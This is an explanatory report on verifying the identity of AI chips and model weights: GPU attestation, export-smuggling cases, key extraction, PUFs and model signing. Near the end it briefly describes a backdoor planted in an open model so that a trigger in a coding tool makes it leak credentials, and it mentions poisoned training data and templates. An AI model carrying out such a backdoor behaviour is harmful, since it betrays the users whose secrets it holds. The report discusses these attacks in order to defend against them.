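The IBM and Ohio State researchers published a longer account of the same system before their 2026 paper. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) explain that they had to piece the design together because Nvidia had published few detailed specifications, most of the system was closed, and the design was complex. The 2026 paper adds that the protections are built on top of older components that move data in several ways, and that Nvidia's patents are more detailed than its white papers but hard to interpret because of their broad legal language.

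The researchers observed the open kernel driver by adding code that recorded what it sent and received. For the closed CUDA driver, they replaced its encryption library with a version that logged every call. From the logs they learned which keys the driver used, but they had to speculate about how it launched a computation securely. They couldn't observe the firmware inside the GPU at all.

The researchers could also test the hardware from outside without any documentation. A GPU has control registers, small storage cells through which a computer reads and changes its settings. In confidential mode, a firewall is supposed to hide most of them from the cloud company. The researchers wrote a program that imitated a hostile administrator and tried to read all 4,194,304 positions in the address range. In normal mode, 7.94% returned a value, compared with only 1,042 positions, or about 0.02%,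 in confidential mode. The firewall works largely as Nvidia claims, but nobody outside Nvidia can say whether those 1,042 are harmless, because the company doesn't publish what most registers do. The researchers asked Nvidia to explain them.

The team used the open driver code to decode 1,588 types of command that the driver can send to one of the GPU's controllers. The driver encrypted the commands but left the surrounding queue information readable. A hostile cloud company could therefore follow the activity and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The 2026 paper's summary of six data paths has question marks for both secrecy and integrity on the path through the closed CUDA driver. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia before publishing. None of these weaknesses would let anyone forge a GPU's identity.

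For provenance, the most telling gap is uncertainty about which controller signs the attestation report. In Nvidia's patents, a controller called SEC2 produces the report, and only SEC2 can access the identity key. A speaker at Nvidia's own conference in 2023 attributed the job to the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), and the talk's diagram didn't include SEC2. Gu and colleagues couldn't determine which account was right, but they suggested in 2026 that Nvidia had probably moved functions from one controller to the other as its designs changed.

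As they say, the disagreement doesn't affect somebody checking a GPU, who performs the same check either way and has to trust both controllers. It matters more to a reviewer looking for flaws, because SEC2 accepts work from ordinary programs as well as from the kernel driver. If SEC2 also holds the identity key, a bug in how it handles commands could expose the key to more attackers. The reviewer can't assess that risk without knowing where the key is.

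### The open agent in Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring service that Nvidia now requires non-US neoclouds to use, became generally available in 2026. The owner installs an agent, a small program on each server that sends data on the GPUs' identity, power use, temperature, errors and workload to Nvidia's cloud. To verify identity, the agent collects a signed report from each GPU with the Attestation SDK and sends it to the remote service, which returns a pass or a fail. This check runs daily or whenever the owner requests it.

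Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100, a Hopper GPU, can sign a report for a customer when it runs in confidential mode, but Fleet Intelligence doesn't use that ability. A fleet of H100s therefore appears on the dashboard without any cryptographic proof of what the chips are.

Nvidia published the agent's source code "for auditability". Owners can read the code or save sample output to see what the agent would send. Nvidia had promised to publish the code when it first announced the software as an optional service. It also said that the agent can't change a GPU's settings and that Nvidia GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors. Chinese regulators had questioned the company about back doors in July 2025. Nvidia's stated reason for publishing the code is to reassure owners about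 the agent, and it doesn't claim that published code is harder to counterfeit.

An operator can modify the open agent to send false temperatures or leave out a server, because he controls the computer it runs on. He could do the same to a closed agent with more effort. Even though the agent is open, he can't make it send a valid report for a GPU he doesn't have, because the chip signs the report. Nvidia describes such signatures only for the GPU's measurements, so an auditor should give less weight to the agent's other data.

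### Open designs for the root of trust

OpenTitan, which Google launched with several partners in 2019, is a complete open design for a root of trust, the part that Nvidia keeps closed. The non-profit company lowRISC manages the project, and anyone can download the circuit descriptions, firmware and tests. The Taiwanese chipmaker Nuvoton manufactures a stand-alone OpenTitan chip, which went into production in 2025. A server maker can put such a chip on a circuit board to check the other components' firmware as they start.

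Caliptra is closer to what an AI accelerator needs, because a chipmaker builds it into a larger chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia presented it in 2022 and published its specification, circuit descriptions and firmware. It holds a secret unique to each chip, measures the first firmware to run, and derives keys and certificates much as Nvidia's design does. A later version added quantum-resistant ML-DSA signatures. The H100, which Nvidia announced seven months before Caliptra became public, uses Nvidia's own root of trust, so Nvidia's part in the project doesn't mean that its GPUs contain Caliptra.

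Outsiders have found flaws in both designs. In 2022, a team led from Graz University of Technology simulated attacks that disturb OpenTitan's circuits, for example with a voltage spike, and found weaknesses in its encryption block. The team designed countermeasures and contributed them to the project. In 2025, Merve Karabulut and Reza Azarderakhsh attacked Caliptra's ML-DSA circuit by measuring its power consumption. With 10,000 measurements, they could recover the secret signing key, which would let an attacker forge certificates.

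The published circuits made both studies easier, which is an argument for secrecy. But both attacks require physical access to the chip, and an attacker with the right equipment could also measure a closed one. The main difference is that with an open design, other makers who plan to use it can read about the flaw before they manufacture anything. Two studies are too few to show that an open root of trust is safer than Nvidia's, which may have been tested extensively inside the company.

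An open design also leaves much about the accelerator hidden. A buyer can read Caliptra's circuit descriptions but can't easily confirm that the factory built those circuits into her chip. The maker still chooses how to load the secrets at the factory, and the firmware in the rest of the accelerator can remain closed.

### Why makers keep firmware closed

Nvidia presents closed firmware partly as a protection, listing encrypted firmware among the security features it added in its Turing and Ampere generations, along with firmware revocation and defences against deliberately induced faults. An attacker who can't read the firmware has to spend longer looking for bugs in it. Chipmakers also have commercial reasons to keep firmware closed, since it can reveal to competitors how the hardware works and may include licensed code that they can't publish.

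These are reasonable grounds for delay, and they don't conflict with Kerckhoffs's principle as long as the tag would survive a leak. But a buyer can't easily find out whether it would, because the public verifier tests only what the GPU sends and can't detect a flaw that leaves the signatures valid. If Nvidia's factory had a fault like Debian's and drew every identity key from a pool of 32,767, each GPU would still have a proper certificate and pass every step. A forger who discovered the fault could list all the keys and make fakes that also passed.

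Outsiders would also find such a fault harder to notice than the Infineon one, which left traces in the public keys. An elliptic-curve public key normally shows no sign of how the private key was chosen. Researchers might notice duplicates if they collected enough GPU certificates, or they could guess the faulty procedure and test it. Otherwise, they would need to see how the factory generates its keys.

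A maker can allow outside review without publishing everything. In 2022, Google's security engineers examined the firmware of AMD's security processor with AMD's cooperation and found 19 flaws, which AMD fixed. Such a review is more convincing when the reviewer is a large customer with its own data at risk, as Google was, than when the maker pays for a certificate. In 2023, AMD published the source code of its SEV-SNP firmware, but not that of the microcode check that Google later broke.

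Nvidia could make its reference values more informative in the same way. If it published the source code of its attestation firmware, with exact build instructions, outsiders could compile the firmware and hash the result. A match with the reference value would confirm that the GPU was running the code they had reviewed. The fused keys would remain secret, and Nvidia could keep its other firmware closed.

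## Can a genuine tag be moved, borrowed or stolen?

A counterfeiter who can't sign a report for a fake GPU may still be able to use someone else's genuine tag. Prosecutors in a New York criminal case allege that smugglers put serial-number stickers on dummy servers. Researchers in a laboratory extracted working keys from Intel processors and passed off one computer's GPU report as another's.

### Labels on dummy servers

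In March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three men linked to Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors allege that it had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China, including at least $510 million worth over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

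The defendants then allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas that the buyer could show inspectors. They used dummies for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025 and reused some for a US Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the second visit, a broker called Ting-Wei Sun and another man allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them doing this.

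The Justice Department doesn't say where the stickers came from, but Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that officials alleged the men had taken them off the real machines. If so, the stickers were genuine, and any invisible ink or secret check digit would have moved to the dummies with them. If the men printed copies instead, a hidden feature might have exposed the copies, but the men had plenty of genuine stickers to study.

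A secret feature also depends on the honesty of the people who check it. According to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), one defendant arranged for a "friendly" auditor. An auditor like that could tell smugglers which feature to copy.

A public check would have been more useful. The indictment names Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 GPUs, all of which can sign an attestation report, which a non-working replica can't do. An inspector could switch on a few servers and send each GPU a challenge. If every server is a dummy, the first one she tests will expose the scheme. If only a tenth are dummies, testing 22 servers at random gives her a 90% chance of finding at least one, and testing 44 gives her a 99% chance. She can publish this procedure in full, as long as nobody learns beforehand which servers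 she will pick.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). A judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). The third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant. Sun's plea doesn't prove the allegations against Liaw or Chang.

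### Keys from fully updated machines

A sticker can't pass a challenge, because only the holder of a private key can answer one. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported in *TEE.fail* that they had extracted such keys, used for attestation, from Intel server processors. The processors had every security update, and Intel's own status check rated them as fully trusted. With a stolen key, the researchers could sign a false report that an unprotected program was running inside Intel's trusted execution environment.

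The attack requires physical access to the server and equipment costing less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at around $170,000. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

The underlying cause is that these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always turns into the same scrambled text. An observer can't read the text directly but can see when it repeats, and the repeats were enough to recover a key. Intel's earlier design for PCs didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the newer one protects up to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with a microcode update.

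Any deterministic cipher would produce the same repeats as AES, the published cipher Intel uses, so keeping the cipher secret wouldn't have prevented them. The researchers also had to reverse engineer how the processors arrange data in memory because there was no public description, which slowed them somewhat but didn't stop them.

### A report from another computer

Chuang and colleagues used a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer, and the checking software accepted it as theirs. They could then run programs without any TEE protection and still pass Nvidia's attestation. They did this without taking a key from an Nvidia GPU.

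This worked because the customer relies on the processor's attestation to know that an honest verifier challenged the GPU. With a stolen processor key, the server's owner can sign an attestation that passes off his own program as that verifier. The GPU's report is still fresh and validly signed, but the GPU can be in another machine.

A dishonest cloud company could buy one H100, rent out ten older GPUs as H100s, and have the real one answer every customer's challenge. It wouldn't need to forge any Nvidia signatures. Hiding Nvidia's checking method from the company wouldn't prevent this, because the real H100 would answer correctly even if the company didn't know how the check worked.

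### When the owner is the suspect

Intel and AMD don't regard TEE.fail as a flaw they have to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations, for the same reason. The researchers had also extracted signing keys from a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP.

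This limit is defensible for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company. The bank wants protection against a rogue administrator or a bug in the cloud company's software, and it can rely on the data centre's guards and cameras to keep out people who would physically tamper with the hardware.

An export inspector can't rely on the guards, because they work for the suspect. The owner of a diverted server can keep it in his own building for years and open it whenever he likes. The price of the equipment hardly matters to him either, since even the old estimate of $170,000 is about 0.03% of the $510 million worth of servers in the New York case. A tag meant to convince third parties about a chip therefore has to withstand the attacks that Intel and AMD exclude.

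It is still unclear how well Nvidia's GPUs would resist physical attacks. Their identity keys are in the chip's fuses, and the H100's main memory is in the same package as the processor, which makes it harder to observe than the memory modules in a server. TEE.fail shows that a GPU's report can mislead a customer when the CPU beside it is compromised, but it doesn't show that anyone can extract the GPU's own key.

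### Registers that look for duplicates

A maker can look for copied tags by recording every check, as McNeight and Lawrence proposed for shirts and whisky. *Putting Unique Codes on Objects to Detect Counterfeiting* (Schneier, 2010) discusses a similar scheme for malaria medicines, in which buyers text a code from the package to a phone number and get an immediate reply. A counterfeiter then has to copy codes from genuine packages. Unless the shops are taking part in the fraud, he needs enough different codes that they don't notice repeats. If the maker blocks codes it knows have been copied, he also has to keep collecting new ones.

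One of Schneier's readers wanted each code to expire after one use, but another pointed out that the first person to check a package may not be the one who buys it. Readers also noted that a counterfeiter could submit many guessed codes to make genuine goods look fake.

The most serious objection was that few people would check. If 1% of buyers send in their codes, the chance that two buyers with the same code both do so is one in 10,000. Even if the counterfeiter prints one code on 100 packages, the chance that at least two buyers send it in is only about 26%.

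AI chips are a much better case, because software such as Fleet Intelligence can do the checking without relying on buyers. But Nvidia shouldn't publish its exact rules for raising an alarm. If a smuggler knew that an alarm required reports from two countries within an hour, for example, they could space the reports further apart.

A search for duplicate serial numbers would probably have missed the dummy servers. If the stickers came off real machines, each number appeared only once, in the warehouse, while the server it belonged to ran in China without a label. Whoever runs the register would have to look for missing reports instead. If a chip that Nvidia sold to a customer in Southeast Asia hasn't sent a signed report for a month, it may be broken, switched off, in storage or in China. A missing report doesn't prove that a chip was smuggled, but inspectors can use it to decide which chips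 to ask to see.

### Tying a report to one machine

A server can appear to contain a genuine GPU by forwarding its challenges to one elsewhere and returning the answers. Cryptographers illustrate this kind of relay with an old story about a beginner who plays two chess grandmasters by post and copies each one's moves to the other. The beginner can't lose both games, and each grandmaster thinks the beginner is a strong player.

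One remedy ties the report to the session in which the customer will use the GPU:

1. The GPU creates a new key pair for the session.
2. It signs a report that contains the customer's challenge and the new public key.
3. The customer encrypts her data so that only the matching private key can open it.

A machine that only forwards a genuine GPU's report can't read the customer's data. It could forward the data to the genuine GPU too, but then that GPU would do the work, which is what she paid for. In Nvidia's system, the GPU's encrypted connection ends in the virtual machine on the processor, so the customer still has to trust the processor. The GPU could name the processor it is connected to in its report, but someone with that processor's stolen key could impersonate the processor.

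Session keys don't help the inspector, because she has no data to send and wants to know whether the box in front of her contains the chip. A smuggler could put a small computer and a mobile connection in a dummy server and have the real GPU answer from China. The register would show no duplicates, and the GPU would never miss a report.

She can make this harder by disconnecting the server from the network, attaching her own laptop, and opening the case. She could also measure how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a microsecond must come from less than 150 metres away. But signing a report takes far longer, and the time varies. Each millisecond of uncertainty leaves room for a relay up to 150 kilometres away. In a protocol that Stefan Brands and David Chaum published in 1993, the device answers a rapid series of one-bit challenges and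 signs a record of them afterwards, so the slow signature doesn't affect the measurement. A GPU would need dedicated circuits to answer that quickly.

### Identity from variations in the silicon

Nvidia writes the key into a GPU's fuses. Some designers prefer to derive a chip's identity from the tiny manufacturing differences that make each chip unique, using a physically unclonable function (PUF) to turn those differences into numbers.

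One common kind uses ordinary memory cells. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1 before any program writes to it, and slight imbalances in its transistors determine which. Most cells settle the same way every time. For example, two readings of 1,000 cells on one chip might differ in 50 places, while readings from two chips would differ in about 500. An error-correcting code removes the 50 differences, so the chip can derive the same key every time it starts. A thief who opens the chip while it is switched off finds no stored key.

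This kind of PUF can be cloned, despite its name. In 2013, Clemens Helfmeier and colleagues read the pattern from one chip and altered a second chip with an ion beam until it produced the same pattern. Few counterfeiters would go to that trouble for each fake. A more basic limit is that the PUF protects the key only while the chip is off, so it would not have prevented the TEE.fail leaks, which happened while the processors were using the keys.

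Other PUFs answer challenges directly. In an arbiter PUF, two electrical signals race through, say, 64 stages. Each bit of the challenge decides whether the signals go straight through a stage or swap paths, and the chip outputs 1 or 0 depending on which signal arrives first. There are 2⁶⁴ challenges, too many for anyone to copy all the answers into a table. The maker records a few thousand challenges and their answers at the factory and uses each pair only once.

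A forger doesn't need the table, because the gap between the two signals at the finish is close to a weighted sum:

D = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄ + w₆₅

Each *x* is +1 or −1, and anyone can calculate it from the challenge using a known rule. The weights depend on the silicon. The chip answers 1 if *D* is positive and 0 if it is negative.

This is much like the secret check-digit rule that a forger could work out from four tags. Here he learns less from each answer, only whether the sum is above or below zero, but he can collect more answers. In 2010, Ulrich Rührmair and colleagues trained a standard machine-learning program on 18,050 answers from a simulated 64-stage PUF. Training took less than a second, and the program then predicted 99.9% of new answers correctly. Designers can combine several races into one answer, but the same group still reached 99% accuracy against six combined races,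 using 200,000 answers and 31 hours of computing.

In 2015, Georg Becker cloned a commercial radio tag containing a PUF after measuring four exchanges with it, which took less than 200 milliseconds. Keeping the circuit's design secret would give little protection, because a forger can test guesses about the design against answers from a genuine tag, as he could with the check digits. It is safer to use a PUF to produce a key that never leaves the chip, and to sign ordinary challenges with that key.

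### Recognising a GPU by its speed

Small differences in the silicon also make some parts of a GPU slightly faster than others. In 2022, Tomer Laor and colleagues showed that a website could measure these differences through a visitor's browser and tell apart computers with identical hardware. Adding the timings to an existing tracking method increased the median time it could follow one browser by up to 67%. That is good enough for advertising, but an inspector who might accuse someone of smuggling needs far fewer errors. Temperature, drivers and clock settings all affect the timings.

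Another weakness of timing as a tag is that a forger who knows the recorded timings of chip 40715 can program a similar or faster chip to delay its answers until they match. The timings therefore have to stay secret, and as with a MAC, anyone who can check them can also forge them. The case for hiding part of the check is strongest for timing, which is also one of the weakest remedies here.

Timing is more useful for setting a minimum speed, because software can't make an RTX 3080 as fast as a 4090. In 2023, Andrei Ivanov and colleagues described a public method for Nvidia GPUs that uses this idea. The checker sends a random number that starts a calculation designed to keep the whole GPU busy, so a machine that has to do anything extra misses the deadline. The test was meant to confirm that the GPU was running the right code, but a similar one could expose an older chip labelled as a newer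 model.

It would also expose the cloud company with one H100 and ten customers, because one H100 can't finish ten demanding calculations on time if the customers all start them at the same moment. The customers would have to coordinate, or one auditor would have to rent all ten machines.

### Revoking stolen keys

A maker can revoke a stolen key once it knows about the theft, but TEE.fail makes the theft hard to detect because the researchers' machines kept their fully trusted status. A thief who uses the key on one machine at a time, and keeps the original switched off, also avoids creating duplicates that could reveal the theft.

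Even if Intel finds the stolen key, revoking it does little to stop the thief, who can buy another processor and extract a new key with the same equipment. Intel could instead stop trusting every affected model, but this would also cut off many honest owners, because it lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 range as affected.

Revocation also cannot stop a smuggled GPU from training a model. Revoking the certificate prevents the GPU from passing a careful customer's identity check, but a buyer in China who knows that his chips were smuggled has no reason to ask for the certificate.

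Makers have little to gain from hiding the list of revoked keys. A thief can find out whether his key still works by trying it, and customers who can't see the list will keep accepting keys that the maker knows are stolen.

### Lists of machines in known sites

Intel and AMD leave physical security to whoever runs the building, so a customer can ask where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that some users of TEEs have begun to check that a machine is in a trusted cloud provider's data centre. In a stricter version, customers send secrets only to processors on a list of individual chips in physically secure places. Several blockchain projects that used to accept any machine with a valid report are introducing both checks.

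With such a list, a key from a processor in somebody's garage is useless, although its signatures are still valid. A thief would need the key from a listed machine, which he could get by evading the guards, bribing an employee, or extracting it before the machine was listed. The previous owner of a second-hand server, for example, could have copied its key before the server reached a secure site, so whoever compiles the list should prefer machines that came straight from the factory.

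A list's accuracy also depends on how inspectors compile it. If the inspectors in December 2025 had compiled one from serial-number stickers, they could have included the dummy servers. Inspectors should instead collect a signed report from each chip, with the network disconnected, and return from time to time to check that the chip is still there.

This remedy works best when the person relying on the tag can choose the site. A developer can send its model weights only to data centres that it trusts, but an export authority has to deal with the sites that buyers choose. A guarded building offers little assurance if the guards work for the party under suspicion, so the authority needs inspectors who are independent of that party.

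The operator may not want to publish the address of every building full of expensive chips, and the list doesn't need to include addresses. A customer can look up the machine she is about to use if the list gives a hash of each chip's public certificate and the name of the organisation that inspected the chip.

All of these remedies rely on some secret, but most of them leave the checking method public:

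| Remedy | What has to stay secret | What can be public |
|---|---|---|
| Switching on a random sample | The choice of servers, until the visit | The procedure and the checking software |
| Register of checks | Customers' records and the exact alarm rules | The way to submit a check |
| Report tied to a session | The GPU's identity key and the session's private key | The whole protocol |
| PUF | The key it produces, or the recorded answers | The circuit and the error-correction data |
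| Timing profile of one chip | The recorded timings | The test program |
| Minimum-speed test | The random number, until the test starts | The test program and the deadline |
| Revocation | The key that signs the list | The list |
| List of known sites | Street addresses, if the operator wishes | The listed chips and who inspected them |

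## What does a signature on model weights prove?

Model weights are data, so a developer can sign the weights themselves. This avoids a problem with chips, where a forger can move a signed serial number from one chip to another. Anyone who has the files can check them against the signature without an inspector or a key inside a chip.

Developers now have a common format for signing models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its signing software on 4 April 2025 and formalised the format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), that June. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) explain in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that signing was needed because users of model-sharing hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face couldn't tell whether an uploaded model matched the one that came out of training.

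### From a folder to a signature

A model is usually a folder with several files, including the weights, the settings, and a tokenizer that cuts text into the pieces the model reads. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers the whole folder at once:

1. The developer's program hashes every file. It can hash portions of a very large file separately, so that several processors share the work.
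2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key.
4. It puts the manifest, the signature and the matching public key or certificate in one small extra file, which the developer publishes beside the model. The model's own files stay as they were.
5. The user's program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on the user's disk, and compares the results with the list.

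Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on a small IBM model called Granite. The signature check succeeds, then fails after the user deletes one settings file, although the weights haven't changed.

If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine genuine weights from one version with genuine settings from another, and every signature would still be valid. Signing one hash of the whole folder would prevent this, but a user who wanted only part of the model would have to download and hash all of it. With a manifest, a user can check just the files she needs, as CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains. (CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is another industry group.)

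The manifest protects only the files it lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that leaves signed weights unchanged but alters a template, a text file that arranges the user's message before the model reads it. Signing the whole folder and checking it at the time of use prevents the attack. Publishers on open hubs rarely sign the whole folder because they treat templates as code they will keep editing.

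### Whose key is it?

OMS lets the developer choose between several kinds of key:

| Kind of key | What the developer has to protect | What the user has to know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Plain key pair | The private key | The developer's public key |
| Company certificate | The private key | The root certificate, and which certificate below it belongs to the developer |
| Sigstore identity | The login to an account | The account's name and the service that vouches for it |

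Sigstore is a set of open tools and services for signing software. The developer logs in to an account, for example with Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the account's name to a new key. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model, so the developer has no long-lived key to lose. But anyone who takes over the account can sign models as the developer.

Users can easily neglect the last column of the table. A forger can sign an altered Granite model from an account called granite.preview.ibm@gmail.com, and the signature will be valid. The user has to know that the right account for versions up to 4.2 is granite.preview@ibm.com. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives this account and the login service. From version 5.0, IBM signs with a certificate whose chain leads to a root belonging to DigiCert, a company that sells certificates. DigiCert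 has many other customers, so a chain that ends at its root doesn't prove that IBM signed. IBM therefore publishes the hashes of three certificates so that users can check the certificates they see against them.

Nvidia tells users to download its certificate from the model catalogue's own server. An attacker who controlled that server could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A customer who had kept the certificate from an earlier download would notice the change.

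### A public list of signatures

Sigstore also records each signature in a public log that it can add entries to, but nobody can remove one without detection. The user's program requires proof that the signature is in the log, so a thief who takes over IBM's account and signs an altered model has to leave an entry under IBM's name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* mentions that the log can also be used to catch a rogue insider who releases a model as if the company had approved it.

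A false signature is discovered only if someone checks the log. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) tells developers to monitor it for signatures made in their names. Until IBM notices the false signature, users who check the thief's model will still accept it. A signature made with a plain key or a company certificate needs no log entry, so IBM gave up this way of detecting false signatures when it switched to certificates for Granite 5.0.

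Sigstore's log lists issued tags, as the European medicines register does, but the log can safely be public because a hash, unlike a serial number, matches only the files it came from. The public log does reveal who signed something and when, so a company that wants to hide its work on an unreleased model can run a private copy of Sigstore.

### Who signs and who checks

Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and calls NGC the first major hub to offer this. Nvidia was still signing models in August 2026, when Nvidia (2026) listed two signed versions of a new Nemotron language model. The signed models include a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Nvidia's signature proves that Nvidia published those files, but users must trust Nvidia's claim that they came from Meta.

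IBM followed with Granite 4.0 in October 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*). IBM still describes signing as an experimental feature.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Google's Kaggle hub automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle account. This saves developers work, but someone who broke into the hub could sign altered models in users' names. The signature also doesn't reveal changes made before the upload. CoSAI recommends signing when training ends and again at publication, so that an insider can't alter the model unnoticed in between.

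A developer can upload the signature file to Hugging Face like any other file. In April 2025, Red Hat said it hoped Hugging Face would add built-in support for signatures.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often users check the signatures on files they download. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured how common and how well made signatures were on Hugging Face and three other registries, but users may never check those signatures. The closest evidence is a remark in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) that producers sign, but checking at download remains manual.

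Nvidia's ready-made packages for running models compare checksums automatically, which catches damaged downloads. To check the signature, under the procedure in Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification*, the customer looks up the exact version, downloads the model, signature and certificate, and runs a separate program. I suspect most customers skip this. Red Hat's add-on for Kubernetes, a common system for managing programs on many servers, checks a model's signature before the program using it starts.

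Microsoft and Nvidia now advise companies to check where a model came from before testing how it behaves, and to record an unsigned model as an open risk (Help Net Security, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026).

### What a secret format would cost

A forger who has read the OMS specification can write a correct manifest for altered weights, but he can't sign it as the developer. For the signature to be secure, the developer only has to keep the private key secret, or the login that replaces it. A company that never releases its weights can still publish the manifest, because nobody can reconstruct a hundred gigabytes of weights from a hash.

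The same free program checks the signatures on Nvidia's and IBM's models. If each company used a secret format, a customer would need a closed checker from each one and would have to trust its results. Red Hat couldn't build one add-on for all models, hubs couldn't reject badly signed uploads on their own, and outsiders would be less likely to notice an error like Java's missing step. Secrecy would barely hinder a forger, who could pose as a customer to get the checker and reverse engineer it.

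### When the weights change

Suppose a developer signs a 60-gigabyte model. A bank downloads it, checks the signature, and fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on the bank's own letters. The bank then compresses it to 15 gigabytes by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Every weights file now has a different hash, so the developer's signature no longer matches. The check fails just as it would if a criminal had planted a backdoor. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this problem with compressed models a "verifiability gap".

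The bank can sign its own version and include the original's hash in the signed statement, which CoSAI calls signature chaining. The signature proves that the bank claims its model descends from the developer's, not that the claim is true. An outsider with both versions could check the compression step by repeating it with the same program and settings and comparing hashes, provided the program always gives the same output. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat because it involves random choices and, in this case, the bank's private letters.

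Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights alone and store the changes in a small extra file called an adapter. The developer's signature on the original weights stays valid but doesn't cover the adapter. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, argue that such models need a check that covers both parts and links them.

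An even simpler option for a thief is to delete the signature file. The weights don't refer to it, and the model runs just as well without it. He can then sign the folder with his own key, and the check will succeed for anyone who trusts his company. So a signature doesn't stop company A from passing off B's model as its own, which is what a thief usually wants to do. CoSAI counts protection of intellectual property among the benefits of signing because A can't pass off its own model as B's if B signs everything.

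The public log may help the owner if the thief changes nothing. Matching hashes and an earlier date would show that she had the files first, as long as she signed them before the theft. If the thief alters even one weight, the hashes no longer match. To recognise an altered copy, the owner needs a watermark or fingerprint, which is part of the model or its behaviour.

### Claims about training

A signature also doesn't show how the developer made the model. Google said when it announced the software that the guarantee depends on trustworthy training infrastructure. If an intruder poisons the training data, the developer will sign a poisoned model.

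Help Net Security describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model. When the trigger appeared while the model was running inside a coding tool, the model leaked a project's credentials. If Alibaba had signed the original, the signature check would fail on the altered copy, but it would pass if someone had planted the same backdoor during Alibaba's own training.

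Developers can also sign claims about a model, such as its training data or test score. The signature shows who made the claim, and a user who catches the developer lying can stop trusting that developer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points to research on stronger evidence, in which cryptographic records let outsiders verify a model's training without seeing the private data.

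### Checking the weights that are running

A signature on model weights applies to the files in storage, as Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the IETF. Someone who controls the computer can swap the weights after the signature is checked but before they reach the GPU. Repeating the check each time is slow because an ordinary processor can take several minutes to hash 100 gigabytes.

Spoczynski and Melara move the hashing to the GPU that will run the model. They split the weights into pieces, hash each piece, and then hash the results in pairs until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. With 1,024 pieces, a change to one piece requires 11 new hashes, one for the piece and one for each of the ten levels above it. The GPU hashing works on current hardware, but the result can't be protected from the machine's owner until Intel's TDX Connect extends Intel's trusted execution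 environment to accelerators.

A customer who rents a model over the internet doesn't have the weight files, so she can't check their signature herself. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU's attestation report identifies the firmware and driver but not the model. *Attestable Audit* (2026) addresses this with software. The company runs an open-source model server in a confidential virtual machine, and the processor's report includes a hash of that server. The server hashes the weights it loads and adds the result to the report. The customer can read the server's code, so she has reason to believe the hash of the weights, and the weights stay secret.

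*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once, at startup, and includes the customer's challenge in the signed statement. *KNOX* (2026) adds hashes of each question and answer, which ties each answer to a particular model.

Hardware attestation could also show that the bank's altered version came from the original model, so users would no longer have to trust the bank's claim that it did. The prototype in *PAL*M* (2026), which runs on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, can attest that one model was made from another by fine-tuning or compression.

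Hashing the whole model repeatedly would take too long on a phone or another small device. *AttestLLM* (2025) instead has the device's trusted execution environment check the watermarks in a few layers at intervals while the model runs. If someone has replaced one of 32 layers and each check picks four at random, a single check has an 87.5% chance of missing the change, but the chance that twenty checks all miss it is only about 7%.

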